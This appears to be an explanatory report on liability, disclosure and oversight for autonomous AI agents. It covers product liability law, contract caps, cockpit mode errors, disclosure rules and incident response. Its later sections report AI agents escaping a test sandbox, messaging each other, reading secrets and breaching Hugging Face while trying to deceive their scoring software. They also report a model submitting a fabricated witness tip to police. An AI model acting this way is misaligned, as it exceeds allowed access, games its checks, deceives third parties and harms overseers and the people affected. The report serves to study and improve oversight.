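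These rules are of little use to the invoice-paying company. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death or injury, damage to property they do not use exclusively for work, and the loss of data they do not use for work. The directive does not create liability for pure economic loss, which is a loss of money without injury or damage to property. The clerk might have a claim if the agent's software destroyed the clerk's private photographs, but nobody can claim under the directive if the agent sends €40,000 to the wrong supplier. PocketOS could not have claimed for its deleted customer database either.

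National laws may also differ more than the EU intended. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) found in June that member states' drafts already diverged on the defence for undiscoverable defects, non-material damage and disclosure. Germany's bill had its first reading in March and was to enter into force on 9 December, according to A&O Shearman's *Germany* (2026).

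A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped some of the people whom product liability does not cover by making fault-based claims easier to prove. The European Commission dropped it from its work programme on 11 February 2025, and Bauer (2026) notes in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* that no successor is planned. A company that loses money through an AI agent therefore relies on its contracts and on national law.

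### American law: no hiding behind the machine

The United States has no general federal law on liability for AI, so most claims depend on state law. Since January 2026, a California statute known as AB 316 has barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A company can still dispute that the system caused the harm, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or argue that others share the fault, so the statute does not determine who pays.

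Agency law gives a similar result. An employer is generally liable for what employees do within their jobs. But the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American common law, treats a computer program as a tool of the person who uses it rather than as a legal agent. This applies even if the program malfunctions in a way that nobody expected. A company that gives an AI agent access to its bank account will therefore find it difficult to avoid responsibility for a payment by arguing that the software made the decision.

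An outsider harmed by an AI system usually has to prove negligence or a product defect. Negligence requires a duty of care, a breach of that duty and harm caused by the breach. A deployer might breach its duty by granting the system permissions the job did not need or by giving one clerk 300 invoices to check in a day. Several parties can share the fault, as Tesla and the driver did in *Benavides v. Tesla*. American courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial loss, so an unpaid supplier would normally sue for breach of contract.

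The pending suits against OpenAI test how far these rules reach when the harm comes from a conversation. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued the company in California, alleging that ChatGPT was defectively designed and had encouraged him. OpenAI denied responsibility and argued, among other things, that he had misused the service in breach of its terms. A few months later the estate of Suzanne Adams, a Connecticut woman killed by her son, sued as well, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced the son's delusions. Adams was not the user in those conversations and had agreed to no terms, so a defence based on misuse by the victim is much harder to apply.

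Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, reported on 1 October that US Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy had introduced a bill on hacking by AI agents, about ten weeks after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. According to MeriTalk, the bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, would apply federal computer crime law to operators who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. Developers would face criminal and civil liability if they failed to install reasonable safeguards when they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could also sue to stop them.

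The bill covers less than its name suggests. It would not apply to the invoice agent, because a wrong payment through the company's own bank login is not hacking. A case like PocketOS would be harder to classify, because the agent used a real credential that nobody had given it for that task. A week later, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reported on a broader draft from Representative Lori Trahan, the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers.

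### Naming the responsible party

In February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held Air Canada liable for wrong information its chatbot had given a customer. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot about bereavement fares in November 2022. It replied that he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. The airline's policy did not allow applications after travel, and it refused him the discount. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told him, which the tribunal member called "a remarkable submission". The tribunal member found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate and ordered it to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

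*Moffatt v. Air Canada* is a small-claims decision and does not bind other courts. It is persuasive mainly because its reasoning is ordinary. The tribunal found that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct policy elsewhere on the site, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a website against another.

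Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets out in advance part of who answers for harm caused by a self-driving car. A company seeking government authorisation for such a car must name an "authorised self-driving entity", which takes responsibility for how the car drives. While the car drives itself, the person in the driving seat cannot be prosecuted for most driving offences. That person must still respond when the car signals them to take over, and remains responsible for matters such as insurance. An act of 2018 lets the victim claim compensation from the car's insurer, which can then recover the money from whoever was at fault.

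This arrangement spares an injured person a long dispute between the carmaker, the software supplier and the driver. The government planned to bring the 2024 act fully into force only in the second half of 2027, so its effect on safety is unknown. The act would not have protected Vasquez, because its immunity applies to authorised vehicles that can drive themselves safely. A test car has a safety driver because the developer has not yet shown that its system can do so.

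### What the supplier's contract takes back

No similar law makes a particular entity responsible for an invoice-paying agent, so the company and the software firm have to assign responsibility in their contract. Standard terms tend to favour the supplier. The commercial terms that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2025 made customers responsible for judging whether the models' output suited their purpose and, with some exceptions, limited the supplier's total liability to about the previous twelve months' fees. The software firm may well copy these limits into its contract with the company, since it cannot recover more than that from its model supplier.

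Suppose the company pays €1,000 a month for the agent, and the firm's liability is limited to twelve months' fees, or €12,000. If a defect in the agent costs the company €40,000, the company bears at least €28,000 of the loss, even if the firm is clearly at fault.

A contract clause that requires human review can create a moral crumple zone, where a person takes the blame for a failure they had little control over. If a company promises that a clerk will check an AI agent's work and a bad payment goes through, the software firm can point to the clerk's approval. The company should accept such a clause only if it specifies what the clerk must check and the clerk has time to do it.

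These terms bind only the parties that agreed to them, so they cannot prevent an injured outsider from suing. The Product Liability Directive also forbids manufacturers from using a contract to exclude or limit their liability to an injured person. Two businesses can negotiate much more between themselves. A company with a hard daily cap of €40,000 has a good argument for a liability limit of at least that amount, because the software firm knows in advance the most that one day's failure can cost.

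Insurance may not cover the loss. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026. These policies mainly cover injury, property damage and certain offences such as defamation, so even without an exclusion they would probably not pay for a misdirected bank transfer. The company should ask its insurer in writing whether its crime, cyber or professional liability cover includes payments that software sends by mistake, without any fraud.

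### A liability map for a wrong €40,000 payment run

Suppose two suppliers on the approved list, one of them a packaging firm, have nearly identical names. Eight invoices from the packaging firm, each for €5,000, fall due on the same morning. The agent sends all eight payments to the other supplier, which has just gone bankrupt, so little of the money is likely to be recovered. The agent makes one payment every ten minutes, and the eighth brings the total to the daily cap of €40,000.

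A liability map is a table, drawn up before deployment, that shows who answers for each kind of failure. The last column of this one lists terms the company should try to write into its contracts. Without them, the default law of the country concerned might leave the company with the whole loss.

| Failure | Who had control | Who holds the evidence | Who owes the packaging firm | Who reimburses whom |
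|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model defect: an update makes the agent confuse similar names | The software firm, which tested and released the update | The firm has the test results; both sides have the gateway log | The company | The firm reimburses the company, and claims from its model supplier if the fault lies there |
| Excessive permission: the agent may choose any listed payee, whatever the purchase order says | The company, unless the firm's set-up guide demanded that access | The company has the signed scope statement; the bank has the login settings | The company | Nobody, unless the firm demanded the access |
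| Ignored alert: software flags the mismatch and nobody acts | The company, which sets the clerk's workload; the clerk only if there was time to act | Both sides have the gateway log, with the times of the alert and the response | The company | The company bears what the agent pays after the alert; the clerk pays nothing for an honest mistake |
| Failed stop switch: the clerk presses stop and the payments continue | The firm if its button failed; the bank if it received the command and did not act | The firm and the bank each have a record of the command | The company | The firm or the bank reimburses what leaves after the command |

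In every row, the company still owes the packaging firm €40,000, because it ordered the goods and paying the wrong supplier does not settle the debt. The firm can claim the money without knowing that an AI agent was involved or which part of it failed, and the difficult questions all concern reimbursement.

Real incidents often involve several failures at once. Suppose the agent confuses the names because of a defective update, and the alert appears straight after the second payment. The clerk, busy with other invoices, presses stop only after the fourth. The button fails, and the agent makes the remaining four payments. The company and the software firm could divide the loss by time:

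| Period | Paid out | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the alert | €10,000 | The software firm, for the defective update |
| Between the alert and the stop command | €10,000 | The company, for the late response |
| After the stop command | €20,000 | The software firm, for the failed button |

The firm would owe €30,000 and the company would bear €10,000. If the contract limits the firm's liability to €12,000, the company bears €28,000. The company should negotiate this limit first because it matters more than anything else in the map.

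Dividing the loss by time is somewhat crude. The defective update caused all eight payments, so the company could argue that the firm should bear part of the second €10,000 too. But the gateway log contains the times, so two accountants can apply the rule in an afternoon. Dividing the loss by percentage of fault might be fairer, but the parties could easily spend more than €10,000 arguing about the percentages.

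The map also helps before anything goes wrong. Filling in the "excessive permission" row would lead somebody to ask why the agent can choose the payee at all. The accounting software could take the payee from the purchase order instead, so the agent could no longer confuse the two suppliers when it pays.

### Strict liability or fault?

Under strict liability, the party responsible for a product or activity pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was. Under fault-based liability, that party pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. (The Product Liability Directive is a limited form of strict liability, because the victim still has to establish a defect.)

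Suppose better testing would cost the software firm €6,000 a year and reduce the yearly chance of a wrong €40,000 payment run from 25% to 5%. Testing would save €8,000 a year in expected losses, so it is worth doing. The liability rule determines whether the firm has a financial reason to do it. The table assumes that a court would consider the firm careless without the tests and careful with them.

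| Rule | Expected yearly payout without tests | With tests | Saving to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | €10,000 | €2,000 | €8,000 |
| Fault, which the company can always prove | €10,000 | €0 | €10,000 |
| Fault, which the company can prove half the time | €5,000 | €0 | €5,000 |
| Strict liability, limited to €12,000 | €3,000 | €600 | €2,400 |

The firm gains from testing only if the saving exceeds €6,000. Fault-based and strict liability both work in their pure form, but the first fails when fault is hard to prove, which is common with AI systems, and the second when a contract caps liability too low. Having few assets has the same effect as a low cap, since a firm cannot pay more than it has.

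Strict liability can make victims less careful when they too could have prevented the harm. If the software firm reimbursed every wrong payment, the company would have less reason to keep permissions narrow or give the clerk time to read alerts. The best arrangement is probably strict liability towards outsiders, who can neither inspect the system nor stop it, and liability divided between the businesses that run it according to their control. Similarly, the Product Liability Directive lets injured people claim in full from any liable company, which can then seek a contribution from the others under national law.

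A contract can also compensate for weak proof. Bauer models a provider that promises a fixed sum if its human backup fails. For the client to come out whole on average, the promise has to satisfy

promised sum ≥ loss ÷ probability of proving the failure

If the company could prove only half of all failures, the promised sum for a €40,000 loss would have to be at least €80,000. In the model, failures become harder to prove when the system that does the work and the one that checks it share a base model, because the two systems tend to make the same errors. If this lowered the probability of proof from 80% to 60%, the minimum sum would rise from €50,000 to about €66,700.

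Courts may refuse to enforce a promise to pay well above the actual loss, because they regard it as a penalty. English courts can enforce such a promise if it is not out of proportion to a legitimate interest, but Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, knows of no court that has recognised maintaining human backup as such an interest. The promise is also worthless if the provider cannot afford to pay. These results come from a theoretical model whose values are calibrated, not measured, so they are more useful for deciding what to negotiate than for forecasting.

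### Would heavier penalties make overseers more careful?

Uber's experience suggests that the threat of dismissal, fines or prison may not make overseers pay more attention. The company treated phone use behind the wheel as grounds for dismissal, and between April 2017 and February 2018 it identified 18 operators who had broken its phone policy, according to the NTSB. It dismissed nine and retrained the rest, but Vasquez's phone streamed a show a few weeks later.

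The low chance of being caught may be part of the explanation. Uber rarely checked the footage, and usually only after somebody reported a violation. After the crash, it installed cameras that sound a chime and send a report to a supervisor when the person in the driver's seat looks away for several seconds. This probably works better than a harsher penalty would, because the chime sounds while there is still time to look up.

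Penalties can influence a decision to watch television at work, but they have much less effect on the lapses of attention that long, uneventful monitoring causes even in people who are trying to concentrate. According to the NTSB, Vasquez had completed the test route 73 times in self-driving mode.

However, some evidence suggests that being answerable for one's work can help. In an experiment that Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 2000, students worked on a simulated flight task with an automated aid. Those who expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of automation bias than those who did not. But the students expected only an interview and worked for a short session, whereas an operator may face a criminal charge and work months of uneventful shifts.

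Severe penalties also give overseers a reason to hide mistakes that the company needs to know about to fix the system. And if the clerk takes the blame, the managers who decide how many invoices one person checks have less reason to change the number. Those managers are usually the better target for penalties because, unlike the clerk, they can hire more staff or slow the agent down.

The company should discipline a clerk who deliberately approves invoices without reading them despite having time, or who switches off an alert. It should not seek repayment for honest mistakes. German labour courts apply a similar principle, under which employees pay nothing for damage they cause through slight negligence. The clerk also needs a way to refuse responsibility for work that nobody could do properly. If 300 invoices were waiting, the clerk could press a button marked "not checked, too little time",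 which would hold the payments and send the queue to the accounts manager. The log would record that, from that minute on, the manager decided what to do about the queue.

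## How should people be told that an AI is acting alone?

The button that sends the queue to the accounts manager helps only if the manager notices the transfer. Until then, the clerk may think the manager has taken over while the manager thinks the clerk is still checking it. Suppliers cannot tell whether a person approved a payment, because the confirmation looks the same either way.

The people around an AI system need different information at different times.

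| Audience | What they need to know | When |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer or user | What the system is doing, who has control and what comes next | All the time, and immediately when control changes |
| Person affected | Whether they are dealing with an AI, whether anyone has checked its work and how to reach a person | At first contact, and with any decision they may want to challenge |
| Third party whose system the AI touches | That a request comes from an AI agent, and who answers for it | With every request, in a form that software can read |

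### Mode confusion in the cockpit

Aviation researchers have studied the overseer's problem for decades, because a modern autopilot has many modes and the same input can have different effects in each. Aviation Today's *Reducing Mode Errors Through Design* (2005) compares this to a universal remote control. Someone presses the power button to start the DVD player, but the remote is in TV mode, so the television turns off.

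The textbook chapter *Mode Error in Supervisory Control* defines a mode error as an action that would be right in one mode of a device, taken while the device is in another. It attributes such errors to the person and the machine together, because they require both a person who has lost track of the mode and a machine that interprets the same input differently in different modes.

Sarter and Woods argue in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* that flexible automation gives the people overseeing it extra work, because they have to know more about the system, choose the right mode and keep track of which one is active. In one experiment by Sarter and Woods, 20 experienced pilots could operate a flight computer in standard situations, but a simulated flight with unusual events revealed gaps in their understanding. Some modes also change without a command from the pilot, for instance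 when the aircraft reaches a set altitude.

On 6 July 2013 Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777, hit a seawall while landing in San Francisco. Three of the 291 passengers died, according to the NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014). During the approach, the pilot at the controls selected an unsuitable autopilot mode, and the aircraft began to climb. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This switched the autothrottle, which adjusts engine power, to "hold" mode. In that mode it left the levers alone and no longer controlled the speed. UPI's *NTSB* (2013) reports that the mode changed at about 1,600 feet and that the pilot, a trainee on this type of aircraft, had believed the autothrottle was "always working".

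Roger Cox, who investigated the crew's actions for the NTSB, writes that the automation worked as designed. All three pilots in the cockpit had expected the autothrottle to engage by itself and maintain the selected speed. By the time they reacted to the low speed, the aircraft could no longer climb away.

Mode confusion was only part of the cause. The NTSB criticised Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training for describing the system inadequately, but it also listed poor communication between the pilots, weak supervision and fatigue. The pilots also had an airspeed display in front of them, whatever they believed about the autothrottle.

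The cockpit also displayed the word "HOLD", which is the name of the mode but does not indicate that nothing is controlling the speed. A tired pilot could think it means the system is holding the speed. Pilots also often overlook such labels. In a 2007 study, Nadine Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens tracked the eye movements of 20 Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator. The pilots watched speed and altitude much more closely than the mode display, and frequently failed to notice automatic mode changes.

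### What the clerk's screen should show

These failures suggest four rules for the clerk's screen.

| Rule | Problem it addresses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the current mode by its consequence | "Hold" was only a name | "Paying automatically. Nobody checks payments under €5,000." |
| Show who has control | Three pilots left the speed to the autothrottle | "Overseer: employee 17, last active 2 minutes ago" |
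| Show what comes next | Automatic changes surprise people | "Next batch at 12:00: 140 payments, €5,600" |
| Announce every change of control until someone confirms it | Pilots miss a label that changes silently | A tone, and a message that stays until the manager accepts the queue |

When one pilot hands control to another, the first announces the handover and the second confirms it aloud. The accounts department can copy this by having the manager click to accept the queue. Until the manager clicks, the payments stay on hold and the screen shows that nobody has taken over.

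The entry for the overseer should reflect what people are doing, because a rota will still list the clerk as on duty during a two-hour meeting. If nobody has used the screen for 30 minutes, it could ask for a click and change to "Nobody is watching" if nobody responds. The company could also have the agent's payment limit drop automatically then. The software can discard the activity data once it has updated the screen, to avoid keeping a record of the clerk's every pause.

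Removing a mode is often better than displaying it. Suppose a "Release" button sends one payment when the clerk is reviewing invoices one at a time, but every payment in the queue when the clerk is reviewing them as a batch. With 60 invoices waiting, a clerk who has lost track of the mode could release them all with one click. Two buttons with different names would prevent this, even if the clerk was distracted.

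People need time to get ready to act, even with a good display. Drivers in the takeover experiments described earlier needed several seconds after a clear prompt.

### Turquoise lamps on self-driving cars

Pedestrians and other drivers can't see a car's dashboard, so SAE International's document J3134 (2019) recommends exterior turquoise lamps that light up while the automated system is driving. Turquoise is easy to distinguish from the red, amber and white of ordinary vehicle lights and the blue of many emergency vehicles.

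In December 2023, Mercedes-Benz obtained approval for lamps that show when a car is driving itself. California allowed them on test cars, initially for two years, and Nevada allowed them on production cars from model year 2026. The lamps also let police officers see that a person watching a film behind the wheel may be doing so legally.

There is little evidence that marking a car as automated changes how others behave around it. In *Effects of Marking Automated Vehicles on Human Drivers on Highways* (2020), Tanja Fuest and colleagues had 40 people drive on a simulated motorway with automated cars that followed German traffic rules strictly. Each person met the cars with and without a marking. The marking made no measurable difference to when people changed lanes, how much distance they kept or how they rated the automated cars' driving. The researchers suggest that the cars' unusual driving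 may already have shown people which ones were automated. They also expect people to adapt after repeated encounters, which a single session cannot show.

Pedestrians may not need this information to cross a road either. For *Ghost Driver* (2016), Dirk Rothenbücher and colleagues disguised a driver as an empty car seat and filmed people on a university campus as the apparently driverless car approached. Most people treated it much like any other car, although some hesitated when it moved forward unexpectedly.

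One advantage of the lamps over a permanent sticker is that the driving system switches them on and off, so they show whether it is driving at that moment. Most notices about AI are closer to the sticker, because they stay the same whether or not the AI is acting.

### Telling people they are dealing with an AI

Article 50(1) of the AI Act requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI. The information must be clear and come no later than the first interaction. The duty does not apply where the use of AI would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person in the circumstances. This exemption might cover a talking toy robot, but it would not cover an email signed "Anna, Accounts". A Mondaq summary of the Act's timetable gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever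 is higher (for smaller companies, whichever is lower).

Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act, as amended in 2025, relies more on people to ask. A business that uses generative AI to deal with a consumer must say so if the consumer clearly asks whether they are dealing with a person. Members of licensed professions, such as doctors, must disclose it without being asked, but only in high-risk interactions. Utah's rule produces fewer notices than the EU's, but people who do not suspect they are dealing with an AI will not ask, and they are the most likely to be misled.

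Whatever the law requires, a company should not leave the disclosure to the model. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an Anthropic experiment in which Claude, while running an office vending machine, offered to deliver products "in person", wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. A model that can make this mistake may also give the wrong answer when a customer asks whether it is human. A fixed line that separate software adds to every message is more reliable.

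### A label for AI is not a label for "unchecked"

Suppose the company lets the invoice agent send suppliers a standard email when it refers their invoice to the clerk. The email says the invoice is on hold because no purchase order matches it. The supplier should check its own records if the clerk has confirmed this, but may do better to phone if nobody has looked yet. The line "This message was generated by AI" is true in both cases, so it doesn't help the supplier decide.

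A more useful version would be: "Our payment system put this invoice on hold automatically. No member of staff has looked at it yet. If payment is urgent, call this number." Once the clerk has checked the invoice, the software can send an update. This wording would help most on the morning when 300 invoices are waiting, because the suppliers who most need the money could identify themselves.

Article 50 takes account of human review in one place. Organisations that publish AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose its origin, but according to Mondaq there is an exception where a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A label on such text still does not prove that nobody reviewed it, because a cautious publisher may label everything.

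Data protection law comes closer to requiring the right signal. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, organisations must tell people about decisions that software makes about them without human involvement, if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. European data protection authorities do not count a token approval as human involvement. But the regulation protects individuals, so it does not cover a supplier that is a company, and a short delay in paying a self-employed supplier would probably not be significant enough to trigger the duty.

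### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a website run by the Philadelphia police. The tip was written as if by a witness who recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near a street named on the page, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had set the model to invent example tasks for randomly selected webpages and carry them out.

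The model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the page did not describe a suspect. Anthropic concluded from the transcript that Claude seemed to be creating example content rather than trying to deceive anyone, though it said further analysis might change that view.

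The tip went to spam and never reached investigators. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal. That is accurate for this tip, but the police did not explain why it went to spam, so nobody outside the police can tell whether the next one would too. A more convincing tip could have wasted detectives' time or directed suspicion at an innocent person.

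As with the break-ins described earlier, Anthropic had a record of the submission long before anyone read it. The company discovered the submission on 28 September, 72 days after it happened, and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay unacceptable.

Criminal law is of limited use here. CNA's *Anthropic AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia police website* (2026) notes that Pennsylvania generally makes it an offence for "a person" to knowingly give the police a false report. Nobody at Anthropic appears to have known about the tip when the model sent it.

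A hard block on submitting forms to real websites would have been the best protection, and a signal would have been a useful backup. If the submission had been marked as coming from an Anthropic test, the police website could have set it aside automatically, and the police could have phoned the company the next morning.

### Identifiers for agents

In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan, Noam Kolt and colleagues propose giving each running instance of an AI system an identifier. Anyone who deals with the instance could use the identifier to look up information such as who is responsible for the system and whether it has caused incidents.

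Websites already receive a simple form of identification called the user-agent string. This is a line of text in which a browser or other program names itself with each request. The operator can put anything there, so an agent can easily pass for an ordinary browser. A digital signature is much harder to fake. It works like this:

- the company that operates the agent creates two linked keys, publishes one and keeps the other secret;
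- the agent's software uses the secret key to sign each request, including the time and the website's address, so that nobody can reuse the signature later or elsewhere;
- the website checks the signature against the published key.

If the check succeeds, the website's operator can tell that the request came from somebody with that company's secret key. An internet standards group began work on such a scheme, called Web Bot Auth, in 2025.

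A signature identifies an agent only if its operator chooses to sign requests, so an unsigned request could come from a person or from an agent posing as one. A signature also does not show whether anyone approved the action. An operator could add a field to record approval, but the website would have to trust that the entry was true.

The invoice agent's own login already identifies it to the bank. If the agent used the clerk's login, the bank would record every automatic payment as the clerk's work.

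### Amazon and the unannounced shopper

A website that can recognise agents can also exclude them. The AI search company Perplexity makes a browser called Comet, whose Assistant can shop in a customer's Amazon account. Before the release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products had no permission to use the store. Perplexity still declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block the Assistant, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). SCC Online (2026) describes this decision as central to the dispute.

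Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant out of the store, but higher courts put the order on hold before it took effect. On 4 August the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals overturned the order.

Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains the court's reasoning. The Assistant takes screenshots on the customer's computer and sends them to Perplexity, whose servers return instructions for the next step. Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's. The court therefore held that the customer, using the Assistant as a tool, was the one who accessed Amazon's computers. A more autonomous agent, or one that contacted the store from its developer's servers, might be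 treated differently.

Konnath (2026) reported in *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* that Amazon had asked the full court to reconsider. On 10 September the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt to bar the Assistant, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

The ruling weakens one means of forcing agents to identify themselves, but it does not establish that they may hide what they are. It concerns only a preliminary order under the two anti-hacking laws, and Amazon can still argue that the Assistant broke its terms of service. The digital rights group EFF welcomed the ruling because Amazon's interpretation could have exposed ordinary users to criminal liability. That risk is a strong reason not to use hacking law to make agents identify themselves, but it does not justify an agent staying anonymous.

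Each company also had a commercial interest in the outcome. Perplexity argued that Amazon wanted to keep agents out because they "don't have eyeballs" for its advertising, The Indian Express reports in *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. Amazon cited security risks, which the appeals court found unconvincing. A sensible rule would require agents to identify themselves and limit the grounds on which a dominant store may refuse them. Without such limits, agents that identify themselves lose the access that disguised agents keep, so few developers will disclose theirs voluntarily.

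### Do labels do more harm than good?

One objection is that people ignore notices. Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch tested this in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2018) by asking 543 students to join an invented social network. About three-quarters skipped the privacy policy, and 98% missed a clause in the terms of service that required them to give up their first-born child as payment.

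A single line in an email is more likely to be read than those long documents, but even a short notice loses its effect when it appears on everything. The invoice agent settles 980 of 1,000 invoices without the clerk, so a supplier who saw "No person checked this payment" on nearly every confirmation would soon stop reading it. The company should put the notice where the supplier has to decide something, such as whether to phone about an invoice on hold. Routine confirmations can carry a small fixed label.

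Another objection is that labels lead people to treat AI systems unfairly. In *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), Xueming Luo, Siliang Tong and colleagues studied sales calls to more than 6,200 customers. A chatbot sold as much as experienced human staff when it did not disclose that it was a chatbot. When it disclosed this at the start of the call, purchases fell by almost 80%.

The customers may have underestimated the chatbot, which could sell just as well. But they may also have preferred not to buy from a machine, and the seller has no right to make that choice for them by hiding that it is one. The result is a better reason to require disclosure by law than to oppose it. A company that discloses voluntarily could lose most of these sales to a competitor that doesn't, whereas a rule with fines applies to both.

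Misuse is a more serious concern. A public notice that nobody checks payments under €5,000 would let fraudsters keep false invoices below that amount. Drivers might learn to cut in front of cars marked as self-driving because they expect those cars to brake. For payments, the solution is to give each audience only the detail it needs. The clerk should see the €5,000 threshold, but a supplier needs to know only whether someone has checked its own invoice. The company should also assume that fraudsters will eventually discover the threshold by trial and error, so it should keep the approved supplier list and the daily cap in place.

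## Do the safeguards hold in a real emergency, and how can that be tested?

A company can have a payment cap, a log, a stop button and a trained clerk without knowing whether they will work together in an emergency. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI had monitoring tools, detailed records and staff on call, but its agents still caused a serious incident, which the company took a week to recognise.

### What OpenAI's staff saw and did

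In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills left their test environment and entered the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The timeline below comes from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date | What staff learned | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with others, and cases of forbidden internet access | The activity continued |
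| 27 June | A security alert led responders to one of the hacking tests | On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it |
| 5 July | After a shared service crashed, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it | Staff rebuilt the service, and the tests resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
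| 19 July | A security alert arrived at 12:03 UTC | Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37 |
| 20 July | OpenAI found evidence linking its agents to the break-in | It informed Hugging Face and blocked the test entirely |

OpenAI had three chances to stop the agents before they broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes these as warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

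The on-call staff's decision on 27 June to let the test continue is the most instructive. The alert was correct, and the responders had traced it to its source, but knowing the source did not mean the activity was harmless. OpenAI does not explain the decision. Presumably, activity that looked like an attack seemed normal in a test of attacking skills.

The team in May and the responders in June knew that agents were using the shared service to exchange messages, but according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders handling the July crash did not know about this or understand its significance. Staff closed the security hole they had found and restarted the tests. Within a day, the agents had reached the internet by another route.

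OpenAI already had software that searches models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but these monitors "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". The company says the current version would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be optimistic, because OpenAI tuned its monitoring for the later review with hindsight. A page would have helped only if the person who received it had stopped the test.

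### Scope, log, override and authority

The scope of the tests was supposed to exclude internet access, but the agents could reach a shared service connected to the internet. After the first breach, OpenAI should have treated the rest of the boundary as unproven.

The log was much better. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, used about 1,300 agent transcripts to reconstruct the events of 7 to 13 July. They identified 1,200 agents that had exchanged 70,000 messages. They also corrected a common account of the agents' motive. The agents already had a way to produce answers to the test and were mainly trying to learn how the scoring software worked so that they could deceive it.

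However, OpenAI had asked the two organisations to examine only that week. The observation in May, the decision of 27 June and the response on 19 July all fell outside it, so the organisations investigated the agents' conduct much more closely than the company's. Outside investigators should be free to choose the period they examine.

The override worked slowly on 19 July, when OpenAI took 5 hours and 34 minutes to get from the alert to the first stop. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets belonging to OpenAI, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. An override is also of limited use if nobody has a complete list of what it has to stop. By 23 July, staff had reported that every job using the main model's family was shut down, but they found another version still running and stopped it on 29 July.

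OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on who can stop a run, which suggests that the old ones were unclear. The on-call staff may well have known how to investigate the alert but not whether they should halt an expensive test because of it.

### The 30-minute rule

The new rules are also meant to settle when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond and who can approve a restart. The most concrete change described in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) is that the most serious alerts now page the safety, security and research teams. If the teams cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

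Such a rule lets staff stop an agent when they are unsure about it, without first proving that it is dangerous. Under this rule, the correct alert of 27 June should have led to a pause two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. On 19 July, the deadline would have been 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the secrets. Both examples assume that OpenAI would have classed the alerts as severe and paged staff immediately.

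Sending the alert can add to the thirty-minute delay. OpenAI aims to send it within 30 minutes after its monitoring surfaces concerning activity, so an hour could pass before anyone pauses the run. That is far too slow for a fault like the duplicated invoices in the earlier time budget. OpenAI is working on software to end a test if nobody answers the page, and eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe cases.

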